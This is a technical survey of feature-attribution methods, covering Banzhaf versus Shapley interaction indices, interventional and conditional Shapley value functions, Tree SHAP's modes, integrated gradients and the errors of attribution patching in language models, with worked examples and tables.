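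Researchers often add token scores together to score larger units of text. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of a word's tokens to score the word, and *TokenShapley* (2025) sums token scores to score sentences. *TokenShapley* also sums over the tokens of the model's response. Linearity justifies that sum because each response token is a separate output, but it does not justify sums over input tokens. *groupShapley* (2021) points out that the sum of the members' Shapley values is not, in general, the Shapley value of the group. If researchers score groups directly instead, a group may score highly just because it has many members, so *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports averages per sentence.

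The guarantee from 2-efficiency is also narrower than the "isn't" example suggests, because it applies only when the model receives the same tokens and the analyst changes only which ones to switch off together. A different tokenizer changes the input itself. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) measured the effect of this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one sentence, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" reduced the probability of the target text to about one fifty-sixth of its former value, the largest effect of any single split. The interaction scores should change too when the output changes that much.

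### Why only the Banzhaf index satisfies all four axioms

Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies symmetry, generalized 2-efficiency, their strict form of monotonicity, and the *limit condition*. The limit condition requires the score of the set of all features to equal that set's discrete derivative on the empty coalition. Grabisch and Roubens had characterized the index with six axioms, including linearity. The new proof uses only four and does not assume linearity.

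In the loan model with two conditions, the pair contains all the features, so the limit condition sets its score to 1. Merging two features of the three-condition model produces the two-condition model, so by 2-efficiency, two pair scores in the three-condition model must add up to 1. By symmetry, each must be 1/2. The same step gives 1/4 with four conditions, and each extra condition halves the score again, as in the Banzhaf formula.

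Any value function is a weighted sum of ANDs, so the result extends to every model by induction on the number of ANDs. Monotonicity implies that a set's score depends only on that set's discrete derivatives. An AND that leaves out some member of the set contributes nothing to those derivatives, so deleting it doesn't change the score. If every AND contains the whole set, merging the features on which two of them differ into a member of the set turns those two ANDs into one. This shortens the sum, and 2-efficiency relates the score before the merge to the score after it.

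The Shapley interaction index obeys the other three axioms, so the theorem's case for Banzhaf over Shapley depends entirely on 2-efficiency. Someone who rejects the merge test can accept the proof and keep using Shapley interactions.

The halving rule also reveals an error in the paper. For the model that outputs $c\,x_1x_2x_3$, Patel and colleagues give the first two features a Banzhaf score of $c$, but their definition gives $c/2$. With scores of $c$, the index would fail its own merge test, because two such scores add up to $2c$ and the merged score is $c$. They also give a score of 0 for Set-QII, which did not reflect the edit to the income tree. Their definition gives $c$, since resetting the first two features takes the output from $c$ to 0. Set-QII therefore rises with $c$ in this example, and only the income tree shows it violating monotonicity.

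A second argument for the Banzhaf index doesn't use axioms. For a model with on-or-off features, one can look for the polynomial of degree $k$ that comes closest to the model's outputs, by minimizing the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ inputs. With $k=2$ the polynomial is

$$g(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

Patel and colleagues use a 1992 theorem by Hammer and Holzman to show that the best $\phi_{ij}$ is the Banzhaf interaction of $i$ and $j$. This holds only for the largest sets in the polynomial, so the best $\phi_i$ in a quadratic fit is generally not the Banzhaf value of feature $i$. The argument also assumes that all inputs matter equally, including texts with half their words missing.

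### "Not a bad movie"

Patel and colleagues also explained BERT's classification of a film review. They had trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The review says that the film isn't the greatest but "is not a bad movie", and BERT rates it positive. They treated each word as a feature and used an empty text as the baseline. On the Banzhaf index, "not" and "bad" had weak individual scores and a strong positive interaction.

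The paper gives conflicting accounts of LIME's scores for the same review. In the introduction, LIME assigns high negative scores to both "not" and "bad". In the experiments, "not" has a strong positive score. In a caption, "not" has a significant weight and "bad" has little. The example is therefore poor evidence about the particular scores that LIME produces.

Patel and colleagues report that the review becomes negative if either "not" or "bad" is missing. The word "bad" therefore raises the rating when "not" is present, though it should lower the rating otherwise. LIME gives each word a single coefficient, which cannot represent an effect that changes sign. An analyst could give LIME the phrase "not bad" as one feature, but would have to know beforehand which words belong together.

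Negation examples show that interaction scores are useful in general, but they don't favour the Banzhaf index over its rivals, because papers using different indices have found interactions in negated phrases. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports a large interaction in a review promising that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed". *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) reports an interaction of 0.818 for "never forgot" on another BERT model, where both words scored negatively on their own.

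### The case for scores that add up

Both of those teams wanted to keep completeness, which the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices violate. In an AND of ten features, the output changes by 1, but the 45 Banzhaf pair scores total about 0.18 and the 45 Shapley pair scores total 5. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such inflation has no simple correction, because its size depends on how many features interact. A reader therefore cannot tell what share of the output a pair score of 0.1 represents.

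Their Shapley-Taylor index uses only the empty coalition for sets below the chosen maximum size $k$. A set of size $k$ gets

$$\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

and all the scores together add up to the output minus the baseline output. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest sets, since the scores of smaller ones ignore everything that happens in larger coalitions. Their own index, Faith-Shap, fits a polynomial by least squares, as in the Banzhaf argument, but with different weights. The weights are infinite for the full input and the baseline, which forces the polynomial to match the model at those two points. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this least-squares type obeys linearity, symmetry, the null-feature axiom and completeness.

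The four indices give different scores for a small voting rule. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of five features are present, and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the discrete derivative is 1 on the empty coalition, because neither feature is enough without the other. It is −1 on each of the three one-member coalitions, because either feature would then be enough, and 0 on larger coalitions. The Banzhaf score is the average over all eight coalitions, (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. The Shapley score is 0, because that index gives the three one-member coalitions the same total weight as the empty one.

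| Index | Completeness | Pair score, at least 2 of 5 | Four-feature AND: sum before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | −0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, $k=2$ | Yes | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, $k=2$ | Yes | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Shapley-Taylor passes the merge test on an AND of four features, but only by coincidence. It fails on an AND of five, where two features' pairwise interaction scores with a third feature sum to 1/5, but the score becomes 1/6 when the two are merged.

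The four scores differ even in sign. Patel and colleagues consider a negative sign correct when the threshold is low, because the features mostly duplicate each other, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a positive score reasonable, because no feature has an effect alone. One way to compare the scores is to add them up over all the features and pairs in a coalition and check how closely the total matches the model's output. The last row uses Faith-Banzhaf, the unweighted least-squares polynomial, whose pair scores are the Banzhaf interactions.

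| Features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −0.44 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.81 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for the smallest and largest feature subsets but poor for those in between. Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest total squared error but gives 0.81 instead of 1 for the prediction the user asked about. Faith-Shap gets that prediction right and is nearly as accurate as Faith-Banzhaf elsewhere. Faith-Shap therefore seems the better compromise for explaining a single decision to a customer, unless the features might later be regrouped.

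Patel and colleagues use the same family of voting rules to criticize the Shapley index, which gives every pair 0 for any threshold from 2 to $n-1$. However, their formula for the Banzhaf score is wrong. With a threshold of $k$ out of $n$ features, the score has the sign of $2k-(n+1)$, not $2k-(n+3)$ as they print. For "at least 3 of 5", the printed formula gives a negative score, but the correct score is 0. The Banzhaf index therefore also gives every pair 0 in a majority vote with an odd number of voters. With three voters, the limit condition requires both indices to give the full set a score of −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call "non-intuitive" in the Shapley case.

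### Interaction scores for large models

For years, these indices were practical only on inputs with about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by relying on the fact that a few interactions often determine a language model's output. In a review saying that an actor "never fails to impress", SPEX identified "never fails" as a unit, while methods that score words individually gave each word a positive score. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut model calls by a factor of about ten, based on the observation that when a large set of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked text and extracts the interactions from them.

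*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to inputs with thousands of features and tested it on 54 datasets. The algorithm extracts both Shapley and Banzhaf interactions exactly from the imitating trees, so users can choose between them for their axioms instead of their speed. The accuracy of both sets of scores still depends on how closely the trees imitate the model. Thies and colleagues found that correcting the remaining error by sampling can make scores for sets of three or more features worse.

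Some researchers prefer Banzhaf scores for reasons unrelated to merging. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image, in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. An input with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs of features. An image with most of its patches masked is unrecognizable, so they kept each patch or token with a probability $p$ that the user can raise above one half. Because each patch or token is kept or masked independently, they could also combine every masked image with every masked caption, which made the calculation 5 to 20 times more efficient than standard Shapley methods.

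Raising $p$ above one half, however, makes the scores fail the merge test. In the four-feature AND, a pair's weighted score is $p^2$ before merging and $p$ after. The two separate scores sum to $2p^2$, which equals $p$ only when $p$ is one half. At $p=0.7$ they total 0.98, against 0.7 after merging, a larger gap than the Shapley index produces on the same model.

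## Shapley values that credit a feature the model never uses

Some methods based on the Shapley value give a nonzero score to a postcode that the lender's model ignores, even though the Shapley value satisfies the null-feature axiom. This happens because the score depends on the values that stand in for absent features as well as on the model.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Instead of using a single baseline, SHAP averages the model's output over many values from the data, and researchers disagree about how to draw them. The *interventional* value function draws the absent features without regard to the ones present:

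$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

The *conditional* value function draws them only from cases that share the input's values on the features in $S$:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose an applicant is 20 years old and age is the only feature present. The interventional version fills in the length of employment from the whole customer base, so the model may evaluate a 20-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The conditional version fills it in from other 20-year-olds. Some papers call the two versions marginal and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold. In both versions, the Shapley values add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output.

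Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compared the two on a very small model. Its inputs are two fair coins that always agree, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and it outputs the first coin: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. When both coins show heads, the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the two coins' scores must add up to 1/2.

| Coalition | Interventional value | Conditional value |
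|---|---|---|
| Neither coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both coins | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of coin 1** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Shapley value of coin 2** | 0 | 1/4 |

The value functions differ only when only coin 2 is present. If coin 2 shows heads, coin 1 does too, so the conditional value rises to 1. The interventional value stays at 1/2 because coin 1 is tossed again. Coin 2 therefore adds 1/2 to the conditional value when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, an average of 1/4.

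The conditional score of the coin that the model uses shrinks as the number of copies grows. With $k$ coins that always agree, the first to join the coalition gets the whole 1/2, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a conditional score of $1/(2k)$. If the model uses only one of 100 such coins, that coin has a conditional score of 1/200 but an interventional score of 1/2.

### An axiom about the wrong function

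The Shapley value satisfies the null-feature axiom here, because the axiom covers only features that never change the value function, and coin 2 changes $v_{\text{cond}}$ from 1/2 to 1. But most people would call a feature unused if it never changes the model's output, and coin 2 never does, since $f(x_1,0)=f(x_1,1)$ for either value of $x_1$.

The two meanings agree for the interventional version. Fixing a feature there leaves the distribution of the other features unchanged, so if $f$ never depends on that feature, fixing it cannot change the average of $f$. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves this, and also shows that an unused feature receives zero attribution under the conditional version if it is statistically independent of the other features.

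Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the confusion to game theory, where players have no probability distribution and there is only one function to consider. Shapley's uniqueness theorem still holds, but it applies only after someone has chosen a value function, so two people who choose different ones can get different scores for the same prediction.

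Features that the model does use can also receive misleading scores. In another of their examples, the model outputs $100x+y$, and the data contain three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output. Yet the conditional score of $y$ is about −7.9 at (1, 1) and about +16.1 at (1, 0), because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, when the output is high. The interventional scores at these inputs are +1/3 and −2/3.

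Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional values also violate linearity is doubtful. They score one model with $x$ as the only feature, another with $y$ as the only feature, and the sum of the two models with both features. Conditional averages are linear in the model, so the scores for the two models add up to the scores for their sum if both features are included every time. The example shows that scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

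### Evidence from trained models

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values still gave the other seven features non-zero scores, while Shapley values with a single baseline gave them zero.

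Some of that credit may come from sparse data instead of real correlation. The researchers computed each conditional average over the training patients who matched the patient in question. If no two patients share a value on any feature, a single feature is enough to identify the patient, and whichever feature is added first is credited with the whole change in output. All ten features then get the same score, whatever the model computes. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces this problem, but the scores changed with the definition of "similar", and the researchers had no clear way to choose one.

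Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the interventional version. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they represent affect each other in the world. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it by hand while leaving the other inputs alone, and setting coin 2 by hand does not change coin 1. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them in Kernel SHAP with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the better definition and warn against changing it to match the conditional averages more closely.

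Their experiments used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Some models used simulated data and had coefficients of zero for some features. Others used three inputs chosen at random from 561 smartphone motion measurements. In 1,000 runs of each kind, the interventional scores were closer to the true contributions than the conditional scores were. However, this result was nearly guaranteed, because the contribution they defined is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The comparison measures how far conditional scores depart from interventional ones, but doesn't show which are right.

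### Neither choice is safe

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They object to conditional values because the analyst must decide which features to list, and a redundant feature alters all the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent coins, A and B, both show heads, and C is an exact copy of B.

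| Features listed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/4 |
| A, B and C | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

Including C makes A look more important and gives B and C a combined score of 1/3, compared with 3/8 for B alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking stand-in, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers. Conditional values are also hard to compute because each of the $2^d$ coalitions needs its own conditional distribution.

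Interventional values avoid these problems but require the model's output on inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which one column is the product of two others. Filling in that column independently of the other two produces rows where the product is wrong, and no such row appeared in the training data. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs can misrepresent its normal behaviour. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels a dog.

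Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A forest of decision trees learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its first five features the highest scores. Interventional explanations failed to do this in about a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

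The interventional calculation failed in these cases because it mixes features from the "all 0" points with features from the "all 1" points. The forest classifies many of these mixtures as outliers too, so the odd features no longer stand out. The conditional answer is better here because someone who asks why the forest flagged a particular point wants to know what is unusual about it, although the interventional scores arguably do describe correctly how the forest treats mixtures.

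### What Tree SHAP does

Tree SHAP has an interventional mode and an older *path-dependent* mode, which Lundberg and colleagues designed to estimate conditional averages without extra data. When a tree tests a feature that is present, the path-dependent algorithm follows the input's branch. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went down it. The resulting average is neither interventional nor truly conditional. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that this method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

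A feature that no tree tests never affects this calculation, so it scores zero however strongly it correlates with the others. But a tree can test a feature that makes no difference to its output. Suppose the two coins agree only 90% of the time, the model still outputs coin 1, and both show heads.

| Method | Coin 1 | Coin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests only coin 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
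| Path-dependent, tree that tests coin 2 and then coin 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both trees compute the same function, but the path-dependent scores match the interventional ones for one tree and the conditional ones for the other. Path-dependent scores therefore violate implementation invariance, which the other two versions satisfy. An algorithm that always picks the best test would start with coin 1, but a random forest, which considers only a random selection of features at each test, could well start with coin 2.

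Filom and colleagues found a similar case in which the two trees test the same two features in different orders and are almost equally likely to come out of training. For at least 27% of the data, the path-dependent mode ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees. Their formulas give these inputs path-dependent scores of −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other. The interventional scores are −0.395 and −0.345 for both trees. More data would not remove the disagreement. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent scores need not approach the interventional ones even with unlimited data.

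The same model can therefore get different SHAP values from different software. XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent mode, according to Liu and colleagues, while Filom and colleagues describe the interventional mode as the default in the SHAP package. The two modes give the same scores when the features are independent, as in the fever and cough trees. The interventional mode needs a background sample, and its running time grows with the product of the number of predictions and the sample size. With FastPD, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, running time grows with their sum instead, which makes large background samples practical for moderately deep trees.

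### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is wrong. Interventional values describe the model and conditional values describe the data, so the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They see a use for this when a lender removes a sensitive attribute from its model, since conditional scores can show that the remaining features still carry information about it. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can do so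 too.

Two further experiments each favour a different version. One used a model that predicted which borrowers would default, and reset up to ten of each applicant's most important features to the average. Choosing the features by interventional score reduced the predicted risk much more than choosing them by the other score. This result was nearly certain in advance, because in such a model the interventional score is the change in log odds that resetting the feature produces. That score is still the relevant one for an applicant who wants a different decision from this particular lender.

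The other experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40, because a relevant gene omitted from the model could still receive credit. A biologist choosing genes for further tests cares more about the disease than about the model, so a score for an unused gene is useful here.

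Frye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that conditional values describe the data. They used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model on every subset of those answers, 1,024 models in all. The average gain in accuracy from adding an answer closely matched the conditional scores for one fixed model.

Recent papers have kept this division. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) relies on a property that holds only for the interventional version, and *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes Tree SHAP's two modes as answers to different questions. The division is a sensible default, but in the outlier experiment the conditional version was better at explaining a model's own decision.

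### Adding causes

Neither version accounts for what causes what. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. More education leads to more seniority, and the interventional version ignores that effect. The conditional version includes it, but also uses education to estimate the employee's age, even though education does not affect age.

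Their method, do-SHAP, was first proposed by Jung and colleagues. It sets the features in a coalition by hand and lets the consequences spread through a diagram of causes: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S=s)]$. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Applied to the two coins that always agree, the methods give these scores for coin 1 and coin 2:

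| Method | Coin 1 determines coin 2 | Coin 2 determines coin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| do-SHAP | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

If coin 2 determines coin 1, asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to coin 2, which the model never reads. This makes sense for someone who wants to know where an outcome originated, but not for someone asking which inputs the model uses. do-SHAP guarantees a zero only for features with no direct or indirect causal influence on the output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates direct from indirect influence, so a reader can see how much of a score passes through other features.

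These methods need causal knowledge that analysts often lack, and do-SHAP needs the complete causal diagram. Until recently, do-SHAP also required a separate statistical formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that works for every coalition, and they reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate, though the exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) is among the latest causal versions proposed.

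### The unused-feature test

Anyone can check which kind of score a method produces on a model of any size by adding a feature that the model never receives. They write a small wrapper that accepts an extra column of data and discards it before calling the model, so the predictions don't change. They then score a few predictions with and without the extra column.

The extra column should be a copy of a feature that already scores highly. An interventional method gives the copy a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged, while a conditional method shifts some of the original's credit to the copy, as it does from coin 1 to coin 2. A column of random noise is a weaker test because it is independent of the other features, so an exact conditional method would also give it zero. A separate noise column is still useful, since a non-zero score for it points to sparse data or sampling error.

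Tree SHAP's path-dependent mode passes this test because the copied column appears in no tree. To expose its fault, the tester can add a split on the copied column at the top of one tree, attach the old tree under both branches, and recount the training examples in each branch. The model's output does not change, so the copy should still score zero, but the path-dependent mode can give it credit.

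The tester must add the column after training. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* notes that trees with small leaves can pick up noise features during training. The model then uses those features, so a non-zero score would be correct.

A non-zero score for the copy means that the method describes both the model and the data. Such a score is therefore not evidence that a lender's model uses a customer's postcode, though the method can still be used to find out whether the model's decisions are related to where customers live.

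## Language-model components that a single gradient misses

In a neural network, unlike in a decision tree, one backward pass gives the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Multiplying each rate by the difference between the input and its baseline gives every feature a score, even if there are millions of features. These scores are exact for a linear model, but in other models a feature that accounts for the entire output can score zero.

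### An output that has stopped rising

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with a single input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x$ a score of $0 \times 2 = 0$. This violates sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score here because $x$ is the only feature and the two outputs differ.

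The same effect, known as *saturation*, would occur with a loan applicant whose income is far above the lender's cutoff. A slightly higher income would not change the decision, but the lender would refuse the loan if the applicant had no income.

Using the gradient at the baseline also gives the wrong score. The slope there is 1, so $x$ scores $1 \times 2 = 2$, twice the actual change. The correct score requires a slope of 1/2, which the function doesn't have anywhere.

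### Averaging gradients along a path

It does have that slope on average. *Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so $x$ scores $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

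The scores always satisfy completeness. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, each feature changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this sum integrates to $F(x) - F(x')$. Each term integrates to one feature's score, so the scores add up to that difference. Kinks like the one in ReLU don't affect the integral, because they take up none of the path's length. The scores also satisfy implementation invariance, since the gradient depends only on the function.

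Other paths from baseline to input also give complete scores, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the entire path, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline.

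In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a limited number of points. Five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8. With 25 evenly spaced points, the score is 0.96. The shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.04 are examples of the *completeness gap*, the actual change in output minus the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues typically needed 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

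### Replacing one component at a time

The same arithmetic applies inside a language model, where researchers want to know which components produce a behaviour. These components may be neurons or *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. In a common test, researchers give the model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to complete, and look for the heads that identify the correct name, "Mary".

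*Activation patching* tests a component directly. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a second one with different names. They then repeat the first run, but overwrite one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation from the second run. The rest of the network recomputes, and the researcher records the change in the output, such as the log-probability of "Mary". If $M(a)$ is the output when the component's activation is $a$, and the replacement changes that activation by $\delta$, the effect is

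$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

The second prompt serves as the baseline, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Patching* that a different baseline can change which components appear to matter. Activation patching applies the leave-one-out rule to components, so it can give too much credit to heads that work only in combination and too little to a head with a backup. $\Delta$, which the studies below call the true effect, measures only what happens when one component changes alone.

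Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from the two original runs and one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

For a single component, the error of this estimate is a completeness gap. With the numbers in the component's activation as features and everything else fixed, completeness requires their scores to add up to $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, which is $\Delta$. Attribution patching's scores add up to $\hat\Delta$, so the gap is $\Delta - \hat\Delta$. In the one-input network, changing $x$ from 2 to 0 has an effect of −1 and an estimated effect of 0, so the gap is −1.

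When integrated gradients is applied to one component while the others stay fixed, it returns the activation-patching effect if it uses enough integration points. McCann (2026) points out in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that this match is a mathematical identity, so it is not evidence that a researcher has understood what the component does.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on five families of language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides the name task, they used factual completion and a task called Greater-Than, where the model reads that a war lasted from, for example, 1742 to "17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Their main measure, *top-5 relative error*, is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the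 range of the true effects.

Attribution patching extends a straight line from $a$, so it ignores any curvature in the function. The first term it leaves out is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One proposed correction adds this term, which replaces the line with a parabola and takes one more backward pass. A multi-step version divides the change $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. If the function is smooth enough, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

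| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
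| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

The five-step correction removes most of the error for three of the four models on the name task. It helps little on factual completion, where almost half of the range remains as error for Llama-3.1-8B.

Integrated gradients should return the true effect, yet in the factual results its error is still 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B. Using more points doesn't necessarily help. On Pythia-410M's name task, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Perhaps the output changes so abruptly along the path that 35 points are too few, or the calculation may differ in some detail from the patching it is compared with. Until the cause is known, it is unclear how much of the factual error comes from using a single gradient. Zhang and Wang's claim that their five-step correction beats integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third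 of the computation also depends on the 35-point figure. When integrated gradients uses 10 points, the two methods require the same computation and are statistically tied.

Integrated gradients is a useful reference here, but running it on each head separately saves no time. With ten points on the path, it needs ten forward and backward passes per head, whereas activation patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass per head. Zhang and Wang estimate that the ten-point version would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for each Llama-3.1-8B task, which is why the table has no figures for it. A faster variant moves all components along the path together, but its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions, so they no longer estimate $\Delta$.

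### The head that ranked 27th instead of 7th

The attention head L4H11 in GPT-2 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) shows how such an error can mislead. Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads by their effect on the name task.

| Score for L4H11 | Value | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

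The completeness gap is 0.765 − 0.174 = 0.591, over three times the estimate of 0.174. The correction closes about 39% of the gap. A researcher who kept only the 20 highest-scoring heads for closer study would have discarded one of the ten most important.

Attribution patching found 14 of the 15 heads with the largest effects, missing only L4H11. The correction recovered all 15 but did not improve the overall ranking of the 144 heads. In a broader test on GPT-2, the median error of attribution patching across heads was only 5.1% of the true effect. The two error measures aren't directly comparable, but the estimates usually seem good for ordinary heads and less reliable for the few that researchers care about most.

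### Why one step of correction can make things worse

On Pythia-410M's name task, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the size of the change in activation. A parabola that fits well near $a$ can be far off at $a + \delta$ when $\delta$ is large.

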